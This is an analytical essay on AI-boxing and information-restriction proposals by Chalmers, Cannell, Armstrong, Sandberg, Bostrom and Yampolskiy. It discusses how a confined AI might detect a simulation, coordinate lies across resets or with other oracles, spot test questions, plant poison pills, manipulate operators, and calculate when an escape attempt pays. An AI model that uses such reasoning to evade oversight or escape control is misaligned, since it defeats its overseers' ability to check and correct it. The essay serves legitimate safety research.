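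Running the minds separately seems to conflict with his advice to remove all hints of design. An inhabitant that found nothing inside its skull capable of thought would have strong evidence that something outside its physics was doing the thinking. It might put this down to a soul, but a mind that had built computers would know that one machine can run another, and might reach the true explanation fairly quickly. Builders could add a fake brain that appeared to respond to thoughts and injuries, but it would have to match the inhabitants' behaviour in every experiment they could devise. The more convincing it was, the closer it would come to needing as much computation as simulating a real brain.

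### Cannell's copy of the Earth

Unlike Chalmers's inhabitants, who would live in an unfamiliar world and know nothing about human beings, Cannell's would believe they were human. In *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, he proposed raising a community of AIs in a simulated world so consistent that they would never doubt it. They would be friendly to people because they thought like people, and they would not try to escape because they would not believe that anything existed outside their world.

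Cannell assumed that the AIs' design would be loosely inspired by the human brain, and that delays in moving information would favour many small, fast minds over one enormous one. He expected computer graphics to look almost perfectly real by some time between 2020 and 2030, and to use less computation than the AIs. He also assumed that the operators would be nearly omniscient, able to listen to an AI's inner monologue as speech, and nearly omnipotent, able to pause or rewind the world.

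Cannell then compared possible worlds by what their inhabitants would believe about a creator. In the "atheist world", his default, the operators would erase flaws and never make direct contact. Atheism would be rational there but false, which amused him. In a "theistic world", the operators would perform miracles and issue commands through a fake god called Omega, who could tell the inhabitants to get on with their work. Cannell thought this might motivate them and steer them away from dangerous truths, but he worried that they would become obsessed with Omega.

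The inhabitants were supposed to do useful research, for example on faster computers or on uploading, the transfer of human minds to computers, so they might discover AI and begin to wonder about themselves. Cannell suggested altering the scientific evidence in their world so that brains appeared more powerful, computers less powerful and AI more difficult. Because too many changes would make their results useless to us, he proposed separate worlds for research on brains, where computers lagged far behind, and for research on computers, where brains seemed far more powerful. The deception would not have to last forever, because the operators could eventually promote the most ethical inhabitants to our world, or keep the simulation going until uploading allowed people to think as fast as the AIs.

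Cannell believed that genes can limit intelligence but do not provide it, which helps explain why he filled his world with human culture. In the comments he argued that human brains are enlarged ape brains with perhaps one new trick, language, and that technology came from the culture that language made possible. Einstein raised by wolves, he wrote, would have had the same brain but would have been severely disabled by our standards. If Cannell is right, a mind kept ignorant of all human thought might be safe mainly because it was not very capable, unless its world had developed a culture of its own.

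Chalmers would forbid human texts because an AI++ could use them to model our psychology. Cannell would hide only the fact that anyone was watching the simulated world, whose inhabitants would already have human psychology or something close to it. If they guessed that they were being watched, they would also have reason to guess that the watchers resembled them, and they would know from experience how to persuade such people.

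### The reply to the alien story

Many commenters were hostile to Cannell's proposal and voted his post down. One grouped it with naive security measures that fail against anything smarter than a human, and asked whether a group of ten-year-olds could keep up a similar deception against a brilliant and manipulative adult.

Cannell replied that he had read *That Alien Message*, in which humanity infers a great deal about its simulators from flickering stars, but that his case was different because the story depends on a conspicuous signal from outside. If information can enter a simulation only during its construction, and afterwards can only flow out, the inhabitants never receive such a signal. He considered an AI that knows its operators exist to be a fundamentally different problem from one that doesn't know it is in a box and may lack the information to find out.

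This is a good reply to the story as Yudkowsky wrote it. The humans in it are far more intelligent than we are, but before the stars flicker they have no idea that the aliens exist. The reply works less well for Cannell's own world, because he did not keep to the rule. His post allows the operators to influence the inhabitants through dreams, small rearrangements of reality and operator-controlled characters, and in the comments he suggested steering AIs into particular careers. All of these send information into the world after it is built. He called such methods "borderline undetectable", but that describes how people would experience them, and the inhabitants might be better at noticing patterns than people are.

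To support the claim that ignorance can be permanent, Cannell took an extreme case and argued that AIXI could never escape from the arcade game Pac-Man. AIXI, defined by the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, is a mathematical ideal of an agent that combines Solomonoff induction with a rule for choosing actions. Inside the game, a short set of rules would explain everything it saw. Infinitely many longer explanations would also fit, including one in which apes evolve into humans who invent Pac-Man, build AIXI and trap it in the game. No observation would favour a longer explanation, so AIXI would have to prefer the short one however intelligent it was.

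Cannell's argument is mathematically sound as far as belief is concerned. Suppose the story about humans takes 1,000 more bits to state than the rules of the game. Its starting probability is then lower by a factor of 2 to the power of 1,000, and if both explanations predict every frame equally well, the ratio never changes. One commenter objected that, given enough rounds, AIXI could learn about a person who was playing the game and might find a way to communicate. That is true, but a player's moves are a continuing input, and Cannell had assumed a game with no continuing input.

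Pac-Man is a convenient example because its rules are complete. The inhabitants of a copied Earth could also explain their world briefly at first, as a real planet with laws like ours. That would remain the best explanation only while the copy behaved like a real planet. Each shortcut in the simulation that produced a wrong result would be evidence that someone was faking the world.

Cannell also weakened his case by saying that he accepted the simulation argument, which he took to show that we are probably living in a simulation. He believed that our universe doesn't contain enough information for us to discover much about whatever is outside. But if he could conclude by reasoning alone that he was probably in a simulation, so could the minds in his simulated world. He had claimed that they would find the idea of an outside irrational, but his own beliefs support only the weaker claim that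 they might suspect an outside and learn little about it. Several commenters then joked about hacking their way out of our universe without alarming the people running it.

### Building a world without seams

The most technical objection was that the inhabitants might detect that their world was simulated. One commenter argued that a world that looks undesigned should follow from a very simple starting point, since anything more complicated would suggest a designer. But simulating a universe from such a start all the way to civilisation would take far too much computation, and if the operators used approximations to save time, the inhabitants could find traces of them.

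Cannell answered that the operators could use known physics and begin only a few generations before the present. Simpler programs could play most of the population, or the setting could explain why there were few people, for example by making them colonists from a starship. Starting late saves computation, but someone then has to invent the earlier history and make fossils, old letters, tree rings and the light from distant stars consistent with it. Cannell planned to use real astronomical data for the sky, which would help with the starlight.

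Another commenter argued that computer games look real only because the player can't build a microscope, a telescope or a particle accelerator in them. A gamer accepts an invisible wall at the edge of the map, but a curious civilisation would investigate it, and would think faster than the people repairing it. Cannell replied that the eye takes in a limited amount of information per second, even through a microscope, so a simulation has to compute only what someone is looking at. He added that quantum effects would rarely matter, because hardly anyone performs quantum experiments, and that people find dreams convincing every night even though a brain alone produces them.

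Dreams are weak evidence because they are often inconsistent and people rarely run controlled experiments in them. The point about eyes is better, but it doesn't fully account for instruments. A detector can record a billion events that nobody looks at and print only their average. To get that average right, the simulation must either compute the events or already have the correct answer stored. The answer could be stored for experiments that people have done in our world, but not for new ones, which are what the operators would want from a community of researchers.

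Readers also questioned how useful the results would be. One pointed out that a cure for cancer discovered in a world slightly different from ours might not work here, so people would have to retest everything and would lose much of the advantage of speed. Another compared the plan to unlocking a box with a key that is locked inside it, because anyone able to build a working world full of artificial minds would have little left to learn from running it. A third worried that the inhabitants might build their own simulation to solve the same problem, and so on without end. Cannell hoped to prevent this by making AI harder to create in their world.

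These objections are serious for an oracle. Operators who want to know which of two drug compounds to test can't ask the inhabitants without revealing that someone is asking. They have to create a world in which the compounds exist, wait for an inhabitant to take an interest in them, and read the results unnoticed. The answer is useful only if the chemistry in that world matches ours, and every detail copied from our world gives the inhabitants more accurate knowledge of ours, whether or not they know our world exists.

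Other commenters questioned whether thinking like a human makes anyone safe. One wrote that plenty of people are not friendly to other people, and another observed that people tend to treat each other well when they have roughly equal power. Cannell said that the simulation was only an additional safeguard. When a reader asked whether he was proposing to put an entire civilisation in a jar for economic gain, Cannell admitted that he hadn't considered the moral implications. He returned to the idea in 2022, after language models had changed the question of where an AI's abilities come from.

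### The symposium on Chalmers's paper

In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses to Chalmers, followed by his reply. Most of the responses were about whether an intelligence explosion would happen, or about consciousness and personal identity, but a few concerned the sealed world.

*Can intelligence explode?* (Hutter, 2012) compared what superintelligent participants in an intelligence explosion might experience with what ordinary human observers might. In an "inward" explosion, a fixed amount of matter turns into ever more efficient computers, and the minds running on it live faster and faster. In a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *Hutter on Singularity*, Hutter predicted that the insiders' affairs would soon move too fast for anyone outside to understand.

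Chalmers's plan depends on operators watching the simulated world, which is difficult if its inhabitants think much faster than they do. If the inhabitants think a thousand times faster, they live through about eleven months during an eight-hour working day. A safety check that takes the operators a week would be out of date when it finished, because about 19 years would have passed for the inhabitants. In his reply, Chalmers agreed that outsiders probably couldn't observe all of an intelligence explosion, though he expected even an inward one to have some effects outside.

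Chalmers thought that the inhabitants might not notice if everything in their world sped up by the same factor. If so, operators could also slow the whole simulation to a speed they could follow without the inhabitants noticing. But he added that a change would probably not be uniform, because the world would contain some unaccelerated processes for comparison. This is a particular risk in his design that runs minds separately from the physics, because if the operators slowed the minds but not the physics, the inhabitants would see stones fall faster.

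The philosopher Jesse Prinz had argued that if we live in a simulation, our creators would probably destroy us before we became intelligent enough to threaten them. Chalmers replied that most simulations would probably run unobserved, with their creators collecting statistics at the end. He thought such simulations would pose little danger, because observed simulations carry the greatest risk of leakage. If the creators see only a few statistics instead of watching for years, the inhabitants have much less opportunity to persuade them. But the creators also get much less evidence about whether the inhabitants are benign, and getting that evidence was Chalmers's original reason for building the simulated world.

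In his contribution, Yampolskiy developed the leakproof idea into a protocol for confining an AI, and held that people should never release the AI even if they had reason to think it benign. Chalmers praised the analysis but was not sure he agreed with that rule. He argued that someone would probably build an unconfined AI+ sooner or later, and that it would be better if the first one were benign. He was therefore still treating the virtual world as a place to test systems before release, a use that is especially vulnerable to an AI that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested.

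The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argued that a mind cut off from the world would not become superintelligent, because intelligence depends on having a body and acting in an environment. He also suggested that an AI's progress would level off if it had no values of its own, and that values develop only in a rich environment. Among the other contributors, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield feared that AI would lack understanding, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn feared that it would lack culture.

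Chalmers replied that if bodies and culture are crucial to intelligence, builders can include them. They could give the AI a robot body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate its physical and cultural environment along with its brain. This would take more resources, and he allowed an extra century for embodiment and interaction with the environment in a rough estimate of when brain emulation might succeed. An AI in a rich environment would also have what Heylighen said it needed for values.

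That answers Heylighen's objection to superintelligence in general, but builders of a leakproof world could not copy our culture into it without giving the inhabitants the texts that Chalmers had warned against in 2010. To respect his warning, they would have to let the inhabitants develop their own languages, arguments and sciences from nothing. Humans needed many thousands of years to do this. A simulation might be faster, but Chalmers had advised the operators to go slow.

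## 2012: the oracle with a removable store of knowledge

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), a peer-reviewed article in *Minds and Machines*, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom assumed that an oracle would keep its background information in a module that its operators could connect and disconnect. The operators could therefore change what the oracle knew between questions. If they wanted it to know nothing about people, they could leave that information disconnected. Chalmers's builders, by contrast, would have to decide what their inhabitants could learn before they started the simulation, and then wait for a civilisation to develop.

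### Three assumptions about the machine

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom made three assumptions about the oracle. It runs on hardware that occupies a limited space, such as one computer, because operators can't contain a program spread across the internet. The operators can switch it off without destroying it and restart it from an earlier state. Its background information about the world sits in a separate module, which the oracle can read but not alter.

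The read-only condition matters most when operators restart the machine. If the oracle could write to the module, it could leave notes there for its later runs, and a restart would erase very little. Keeping the module separate from the oracle's memories of its conversations lets operators erase those memories without risking the background information they deliberately gave the oracle.

The operators who want to know which of two drug compounds to test could fill the module with chemistry and physiology and leave out history, psychology and computer design. The oracle could then compare the compounds without having read anything about how people persuade each other or the kind of processor it was running on.

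This works only if the part of the oracle that reasons is still intelligent when it has few facts to reason about. Many AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s, called expert systems, had a similar structure. They kept rules supplied by specialists, such as doctors, in one store, and a general program called an inference engine applied them. Engineers could replace the medical rules with rules about another subject and keep the engine. But the engine was fairly simple, and nearly all the system's competence came from the rules. So expert systems are evidence that people can separate knowledge from reasoning, but poor evidence that the reasoning is worth much without the knowledge.

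Operators would also have to sort knowledge by subject, which is difficult because subjects such as chemistry contain information about people. The periodic table, for example, includes einsteinium and californium, which are named after a person and a place. Editors could rename the elements, but they could hardly remove the human body from a physiology textbook. An oracle that knows what adults weigh, how long they live and which diseases kill them knows a good deal about its operators.

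The most serious difficulty is how the reasoning part acquired its skill. Armstrong's companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, discusses training an oracle by human feedback, rewarding it for responses that people like. He thought builders might well train an early self-improving AI mainly this way. He warned that such training teaches social engineering, because the oracle learns which responses bring rewards and builds an extensive model of the people who give them. People might be unable to find that model even with the oracle's complete code.

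An oracle trained like this would store its understanding of people in the part that reasons. If operators disconnected the module, the oracle would lose its reference material but keep what it had learned about pleasing its trainers. This doesn't refute Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, who presented the module as a convenient assumption rather than a forecast. But the module controls what an oracle knows only if the oracle has learned nothing important by other means, a condition that language models later failed almost completely.

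### Fewer answers and less feedback

*Thinking inside the box* includes, among its epistemic capability controls, restricting the oracle's answers to "yes", "no" or "undetermined". This prevents the oracle from flattering, threatening, telling stories or changing the subject, as it could if it were able to send long messages, so only the operators can choose what to discuss.

The number of possible answer sequences still grows quickly with the number of questions. Twenty such answers allow 3^20, or about 3.5 billion. A probability to three significant figures allows 900 different answers, even before counting where the decimal point goes. Six three-way answers allow only 729 sequences. Operators who switched from words to numbers to ask fewer questions could therefore give the oracle as many possible outputs in one reply as it previously had in six.

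A narrow output also limits what the oracle can learn, because it has little chance to experiment on the operators. A salesman can try a remark, watch the customer's face and adjust the next remark. The oracle would have to answer "no" where it might have answered "yes", then infer the operators' reaction from their next question. It could run very few such experiments and would learn little from each.

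Operators who get less information from each answer have to ask more questions, and each question gives the oracle information. Suppose they want 1,000 bits of advice, which is about 125 typed characters. If each question has three possible answers, they need at least 631 questions. At a hundred characters per question, they will have typed over 63,000 characters, or roughly ten thousand words, about what they want and what they don't know. Limiting only the output may therefore leave the oracle much better informed about its operators than an ordinary conversation would.

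### Resetting after each run

Resetting would deal with much of that problem. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom credited the suggestion to the philosopher Toby Ord, though the general idea is older. Turney's *Controlling Super-Intelligent Machines* (1991) mentioned a proposal to wipe a machine's memory after each job.

The operators save the oracle's state before anyone talks to it. They connect the background module, ask a question, write down the answer and restore the saved state. As far as the oracle can tell, the next question is the first it has ever received. It doesn't know what the operators asked yesterday, which answers they believed, or who was on duty. It therefore can't gradually win someone's confidence over several conversations or carry out a plan that depends on remembering earlier steps.

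Among the remaining epistemic measures, Armstrong considered resetting the most useful, followed by virtual worlds and then by limits on the oracle's input. This ranking makes sense given his argument that a superintelligence could extract an unknowable amount of information from any question. A reset removes everything the oracle inferred, including inferences no human could have anticipated, so the operators don't need to know what a question revealed.

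The operators still remember earlier runs, however. If every run is courteous and correct about small matters, they will come to trust the oracle, although no single run has earned that trust. They may also accidentally undo a reset by describing the previous answer in a follow-up question. In the bulldozer project discussed below, they might reset the oracle six hundred times, but if they paste a summary of the project into each question, they effectively restore its memory of the project.

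A reset oracle can cooperate with its other runs without memory. *Thinking inside the box* acknowledges that an oracle could get around resetting. For instance, it might reason that every other run starts from the same state and will reach the same conclusions. If it decides to favour whichever option leads people to build more computers, it can expect the other runs to do the same. Together, the runs would steer people that way for years without any run knowing what the others said. Resetting prevents this only if the oracle has no interest in what happens after its own run, which depends on its goals.

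The assumption that operators can switch the oracle off may also fail for non-technical reasons. In the companion paper, Armstrong worried that an oracle might become so important to the economy that nobody would dare to turn it off. The ability to restore a saved state can also make an AI more powerful, not just safer. He described saving an AI when it was fresh and motivated, reloading it whenever it flagged, and combining copies trained in different skills into a committee that no human group could match. An operator under commercial pressure would have reasons to use saved states this way.

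### Virtual worlds, one inside another

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also considered running the oracle in a virtual world, so that it would be mistaken about where it was and who was questioning it. Unlike the inhabitants of Chalmers's virtual world, who were never to receive a message from outside, an oracle has to receive questions. Its operators would have to disguise them as questions from somebody inside its world, such as an engineer in a fictional country.

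Such a world would withhold more than the other measures do. A three-valued oracle knows that people are reading its answers, and an oracle that is reset can work this out again on every run. A successfully deceived oracle would be wrong about who its readers are. It might become an expert at manipulating the fictional engineer and still have no plan suited to the real operators.

The worlds can also be nested, so an oracle that breaks out of one finds itself in another. In the companion paper Armstrong called these "fake levels of reality" and described them as virtual machines inside other machines that are also virtual. An oracle might exploit a flaw in its world to reach what looks like a laboratory network with an internet connection. If that network is another simulation, the operators learn that the oracle was trying to escape and can switch it off before it affects anything real.

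This resembles what Armstrong called a honey-pot, a forbidden resource that operators leave within reach to see whether the oracle takes it. He thought honey-pots were important during early development but nearly useless against a superintelligence. He compared them to the apple in the Garden of Eden, which tests Adam and Eve only because they are less clever than God. An oracle that understood the purpose of nested worlds could see a convenient exit as a trap.

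That suspicion might keep the oracle in place, but only if it is very strong. Suppose the oracle values staying where it is at 1, a real escape at 1,000 and a failed attempt at 0, and believes with probability q that the exit leads to another simulation. An attempt is then worth 1,000 × (1 − q), so the oracle will try to leave unless q is above 99.9 percent. This threshold rises as the oracle places more value on a real escape.

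Deceiving an oracle also conflicts with deterring it, because a disguise works best if the oracle never suspects that its world is artificial, while deterrence works best if it always suspects this, even after it seems to have escaped. An oracle suspicious enough to doubt that any escape was real would presumably also distrust the fictional engineer.

### A better bulldozer and a higher income tax

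Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that the value of these disguises depends on what people want to ask. Operators can withhold detailed knowledge of human beings and their world from an oracle that answers only technical questions. An oracle that answers social or economic questions needs that knowledge, and it is then hard to see how operators could keep it deceived. Their examples include a technical question about how to build a better bulldozer and an economic one about what a 1% rise in income tax would do.

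To design a bulldozer, the oracle needs to know about steel, engines, hydraulics and soil, but not about who wants the ground cleared. The operators could attribute the question to an imaginary builder on an imaginary planet, provided that metals and soils there behave like ours. They could even hide the driver's shape by specifying a sealed cab of a certain size and weight. The oracle would still be far from knowing what frightens its questioners, though it would learn the local gravity, the available fuels and roughly how advanced their industry was. It might also guess that they were smaller than the machine.

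The word "better" covers more than it seems to. A bulldozer can be better because it is cheaper, quieter, safer or easier to repair, and an engineer chooses among these using knowledge of wages, who lives near the site and how much people will pay to avoid an accident. Operators could reduce all this to a formula that puts a price on each decibel and each hour of repair. The oracle would then receive the prices without the reasons for them, which would give it less to infer from, though it could still learn something about what people value.

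The income tax question can't be disguised in a similar way. The effects depend on how many people work fewer hours, ask for higher pay, move abroad, hide income or vote against the government. An oracle can't predict these without detailed knowledge of how people in that country earn, spend and think. If the operators change the facts to protect the disguise, they get a prediction about a different country, but accurate facts would tell the oracle about the society outside its box, including what its people respond to.

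The operators could try describing people abstractly, as ten million "agents" that each respond to a "charge" according to some equation. This might hide the subject, but somebody would first have to write the right equations, leaving the oracle only the arithmetic. Writing the equations is the hard part, and the operators wanted the oracle because they could not do it themselves.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* agrees that fake levels of reality are useful for a highly technical oracle that answers highly technical questions. One of its arguments also makes such an oracle more plausible. Armstrong pointed out that evolution has made people very good at social and spatial tasks but less good at science and technology, so an AI that equalled us socially would probably be far ahead of us technically. By the same reasoning, builders might have an AI that designs excellent bulldozers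 well before they have one that understands taxpayers, and they would lose little by withholding information about taxpayers from it.

Limits on an oracle's output and limits on its knowledge suit opposite kinds of question. "Would a 1% rise in income tax increase revenue next year?" needs only a three-way answer, but the oracle must know a great deal about people to give it. Designing a bulldozer requires little knowledge of people, but the answer is a set of drawings, which would take too long to obtain through yes-or-no questions. The operators could find the best of 1,024 designs with ten such questions, each halving the list, but they would have to supply the designs themselves.

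Questioners who let the oracle send full drawings give it a large channel. Armstrong warned that an oracle could offer brilliant technology with an undetectable "poison pill". An oracle ignorant of human beings wouldn't know what harms them, so it would find it harder to choose a harmful addition. But if it guessed that its questioners would build the bulldozer, it could still add something that served its own purposes, such as a controller far more powerful than the machine needed.

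The technical oracle is therefore the best case for information restriction, but even there the operators have to trust a disguise that they can't test against an intelligence greater than their own. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that people should not use the virtual-world method without serious improvement. In the companion paper, Armstrong was more optimistic about capability control as a whole. He thought people probably already had a good idea of how to do it, and he expected larger gains from research on an oracle's motives. His optimism seems fair for physical barriers and wiring, whose effects engineers understand, but much too generous for virtual worlds.

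### What an oracle can guess about tests and about other oracles

Operators might discover a dishonest oracle by checking its answers, if they can keep it from knowing which ones they will check. They could mix questions whose answers they already know with questions they need answered. The 2012 paper notes that the oracle might be able to tell the two apart. Test questions tend to be ones that people could have solved themselves, and they often have no consequences. An oracle that behaved well on those questions and badly on the others would pass. Researchers have since measured how well language models recognise tests.

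The companion paper contains a better version. The operators ask only questions that they could solve themselves, given enough time. Once the oracle has answered them all, the operators choose some answers at random, perhaps a thousand, and check those exhaustively. The oracle can't infer which answers they will check, because they haven't chosen yet when it answers. This is a stronger kind of ignorance than any in the virtual worlds, because greater intelligence doesn't help to predict a fair random draw.

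The method is good at catching an oracle that lies often. If one answer in a hundred is false, a random sample of a thousand will almost certainly include at least one false answer. But if the oracle lies only once in 100,000 answers, when a lie would help it most, a sample of that size has a 1 percent chance of including the lie. The method also excludes questions that people could never solve unaided, which are the ones they would most want a superintelligence to answer.

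Comparing the answers of several isolated oracles also works best if the oracles don't know about one another. But Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom advised operators to assume that each oracle knows the others exist. An oracle could easily guess this, since anyone able to build one oracle could build another, and cautious people would compare them. It could then look for the lie that the others are most likely to choose. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom they cite, had studied how people coordinate without talking. For example, two friends who lose each other in a strange city may both go to the main station because each expects the other to think of it.

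Here too the precautions interfere with one another, because tightly limiting how much the oracles can say makes comparing their answers a less reliable way to catch lies. Two lies invented separately will rarely match if the answers are long. But if the oracles can say only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", each question has at most two wrong answers, and two lying oracles that pick between them at random will agree half the time.

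### Limiting the oracle's rewards

Armstrong later worked out versions of output throttling and resetting that do not depend on what the oracle knows. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) made worst-case assumptions about the oracle's intelligence. In their model, the oracle always prefers to escape, and at least one message it might send would eventually set it free. They then asked how people could still get useful answers from it.

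Their low-bandwidth oracle chooses from a list of answers that its operators have judged safe. The list might contain only "yes" and "no", or every message shorter than the shortest message that could be dangerous. Nobody knows that length, so the second kind of list depends on an estimate. The oracle must also care only about the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous in combination. Resetting the oracle erases its record of such a series, but caring only about the next reward also removes its reason to contribute to one.

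A second oracle can bring the problem back. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagined operators who consider any 5-bit message safe but whose question has 1,024 possible answers, so the reply needs 10 bits. They ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each half comes from a list of 32 safe messages, but nobody has judged the 1,024 combinations. If the operators can verify and reward the first half before they run the second oracle, the problem doesn't arise. If they can judge only the complete answer, both oracles do better by each contributing half of a message that gets them released.

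Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, puts no limit on the length of an answer. After the oracle replies, a random device usually switches it off with no reward, and only then do people read what it wrote. Occasionally the device hides the reply from everyone, in what they call an erasure. An automatic system then waits to see what happens in the world and scores the oracle on its accuracy. If F is the quantity in question, o the oracle's estimate, and I equals 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, a suitable reward is

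R = −I × (F − o)².

The oracle can lose reward only when its reply is erased, so it does best by reporting the average value it expects F to have when nobody reads the reply. It gains nothing by writing something persuasive, because whenever people do read the reply, the oracle has already stopped and its reward is fixed at zero. This holds only as long as the oracle can't manipulate the automatic scoring system. Operators who ask whether a medical treatment works have to try the treatment after an erasure, since otherwise there is no result to score. They also must not put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people act on the second oracle's answer.

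Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When nobody saw a forecast, the companies earned from 0 to 25. When investors saw one, a company earned 70 percent of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60 percent of the forecast. The network learned to predict the unseen cases almost perfectly, but its forecasts were wrong once investors read them. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 when investors saw a forecast of 6. An oracle rewarded for accuracy in the cases investors did see would have learned to forecast 10.5, because the company would then have earned 10.5. The test was very simple, and the network could not escape or manipulate anyone, so the result illustrates what an oracle learns from this reward but doesn't show that the design would contain a powerful one.

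The approach changed considerably for questions about people, such as the effect of an income tax rise. A government could ask a counterfactual oracle that had read every economics textbook, as long as the government was prepared to sometimes raise the tax without seeing the reply. Armstrong and O'Rourke even treated knowledge of people as useful. They suggested that a low-bandwidth oracle could choose among research projects if it was "sufficiently smart and knowledgeable about us and our future reactions". The operators would fund its choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better they thought its project had done. They would not have to define success beforehand, because the oracle could work out what would impress them.

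## 2012 to 2014: Yampolskiy's confinement protocol and Bostrom's stunting

Security engineers usually assume that an attacker knows how a system works, a principle that the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for military ciphers in 1883. Yampolskiy made the same assumption about AI in *Leakproofing the singularity*, his contribution to the 2012 symposium on Chalmers's paper. In chapter 9 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom counted information restriction among the main ways of limiting a superintelligence, but gave several reasons to doubt that it would keep a capable mind ignorant.

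### Questions with two equally likely answers

Chalmers had described a world from which nothing escapes but conceded that nobody could build one. Yampolskiy turned this ideal into an engineering task, which he called the AI confinement problem after Lampson's problem for ordinary programs. The task is to restrict an AI to an environment from which it can't communicate without authorisation. An AI can breach this restriction without leaving its computer, by sending any message the operators did not permit. But the AI need not be ignorant, because the operators may authorise whatever information they like.

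Yampolskiy ranked levels of communication with the AI from unrestricted to none. He recommended a level in between, at which operators ask only "safe questions". A question is safe if a human could find the answer without a superintelligence's help. It should also have only two possible answers, which the operators consider equally likely, so that the AI's reply fits in one bit.

Yampolskiy's example is a scientist with two potential cures for cancer, exactly one of which works. Each would take about three years to develop and test. If the scientist chooses by tossing a coin, the cure arrives after three years half the time and six years the other half, an average of four and a half. An honest AI reduces the wait to three years, and a dishonest one increases it to six. Yampolskiy argued that the AI could speed up progress but could not change the outcome, since a very lucky guesser might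 have done the same.

That slightly overstates the case, because a delay of three years matters a great deal to people who have cancer. But a short calculation shows what the comparison with a guesser is worth. Suppose that the operators ask k questions, and that if they had settled them all by tossing a coin, the chance of some disaster would have been p. There are 2^k possible sequences of answers, and a coin produces each with probability 1/2^k. A hostile AI can do no worse than give the most harmful sequence every time, so the chance of disaster is at most

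2^k × p.

One safe question can therefore at most double the risk the operators would have run by flipping a coin for the answer. Ten questions can multiply that risk by up to 1,024 and twenty by up to about a million, at which point the limit offers very little protection. Each answer in a long series might look like luck, even though the whole series would almost never occur by chance.

### An AI that has read the protocol

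Yampolskiy believed his protocol to be "verifiably secure against information leaking" even if the AI had read a full description of it. He had good grounds for believing this about the answers, because the limit above depends on how many questions the operators ask, and an AI can't raise it by learning the rules. Chalmers's simulated world is much more fragile, because it stops working as intended once an inhabitant learns that people are watching.

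The word "verifiably" is harder to justify for covert channels, since Lampson had doubted that any rigorous method could find them all. A full description of the protocol would also show the AI which channels the protocol's designers had considered and where they might not have looked. Publishing the rule about answers is therefore harmless to the operators, but publishing the details of the building and the machine might weaken the confinement.

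Most of Yampolskiy's rules limit what the AI can say. Restricting it to two answers limits how much it can communicate, and requiring that people could find the answer themselves limits what any one reply can achieve. He also wanted a group of experts to check that each question was safe to ask. They could also use this review to remove revealing details, though that was not its stated purpose.

Two of Yampolskiy's precautions also affect what the AI learns. "Unintelligent programs" with no option to release the AI were to handle all supervision, maintenance and interaction. This was meant to protect the staff from persuasion, but it would also prevent the AI from watching how they react. At the strictest level of his scale, which allows no communication, the AI receives nothing from its operators and is of no use to them.

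At the level Yampolskiy recommended, the question about cancer would reveal about as much to the AI about its operators as the question about two drug compounds. Chalmers would have considered such a question a serious leak. Yampolskiy could allow it because the limit he relied on holds however much the AI knows. Ignorance would still help, since an AI that knew nothing about people might not know which answers would harm them, and would probably do much less damage than the limit allows.

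### Whether safe questions are worth asking

An early reader objected that a clever AI could exploit an unintelligent program as well as a person. The reader also couldn't see how anyone would construct a safe question about anything nontrivial, or what would stop a determined superintelligence from getting people to relax the rules bit by bit.

The objection about programs is strongest for maintenance. Engineers could very thoroughly check a program that passes on a single bit, but software that diagnoses and repairs a complicated machine is larger and more likely to contain mistakes.

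The example of the two cures shows that useful safe questions exist. There can't be many, because somebody must first reduce a problem to two options that leave the experts undecided, and this is often most of the work. If the experts thought that one cure had a 90 percent chance of working, the question would fail the test. "How can we cure cancer?" fails it completely. A laboratory could save a lot of time by asking safe questions at every stage of its research, but the guarantee is weakest for a long series of questions like this.

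Yampolskiy's protocol had no rule to prevent its gradual relaxation, which an AI could encourage by being right every time. He dealt with such problems mainly by making modest claims for the protocol. In the abstract, he wrote only that it "might delay" harm. In *The AI containment problem*, a later version for general readers, he still thought long-term secure confinement unlikely and hoped to give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution. Armstrong and Yampolskiy, in *Security solutions for intelligent and complex systems*, also conceded that people might fall for an oracle's social engineering or come to depend on it. But they maintained that an oracle is strictly safer than an AI that is free to act.

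The value of extra time depends on how people use it. Yampolskiy and a colleague later suggested that researchers could develop cheap confinement software for projects that unexpectedly produce a powerful AI without having prepared for it. Such an AI might be limited enough for the software to hold it. They also warned that a team running standard confinement software might feel it had done its duty and not seek other safeguards.

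### Boxing the machine and boxing its information

Bostrom distinguished methods that limit what an AI can do from methods that shape what it wants. The first group consists of boxing, incentives, stunting and tripwires. According to *Superintelligence*, people must put some control methods in place before a system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may be able to stop them from doing so.

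The philosopher John Danaher explained Bostrom's chapter in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He described an AI as a processor with channels for input and output. Physical boxing encloses the machine, removes equipment such as robotic arms, and shields the electronics so that they can't transmit signals. Bostrom had few objections to this but worried that it might create a false sense of security. Danaher illustrated the worry by asking how many of his readers had thought of signals from the electronics before he mentioned them.

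Informational boxing restricts what passes into and out of the machine. In its extreme form, an AI with no internet connection receives typed questions and can answer only "yes" or "no". Bostrom was sceptical of this too, because the people who type the questions and read the answers can be manipulated. He thought operators could combine the two kinds of box but could not achieve perfect isolation, since any human contact compromises it. He also expected some sponsors to reject a box that made their AI less useful.

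### Stunting, and the search for a middle

Boxing controls the channels between an AI and the world, whereas stunting weakens the AI itself. Operators can stunt an AI by running it on slow hardware, giving it little memory or limiting the information it has. Danaher noticed that limiting its information overlaps with informational boxing. The AI lacks the same facts whether an operator refuses to connect it to a library (boxing) or builds it without the library's contents (stunting).

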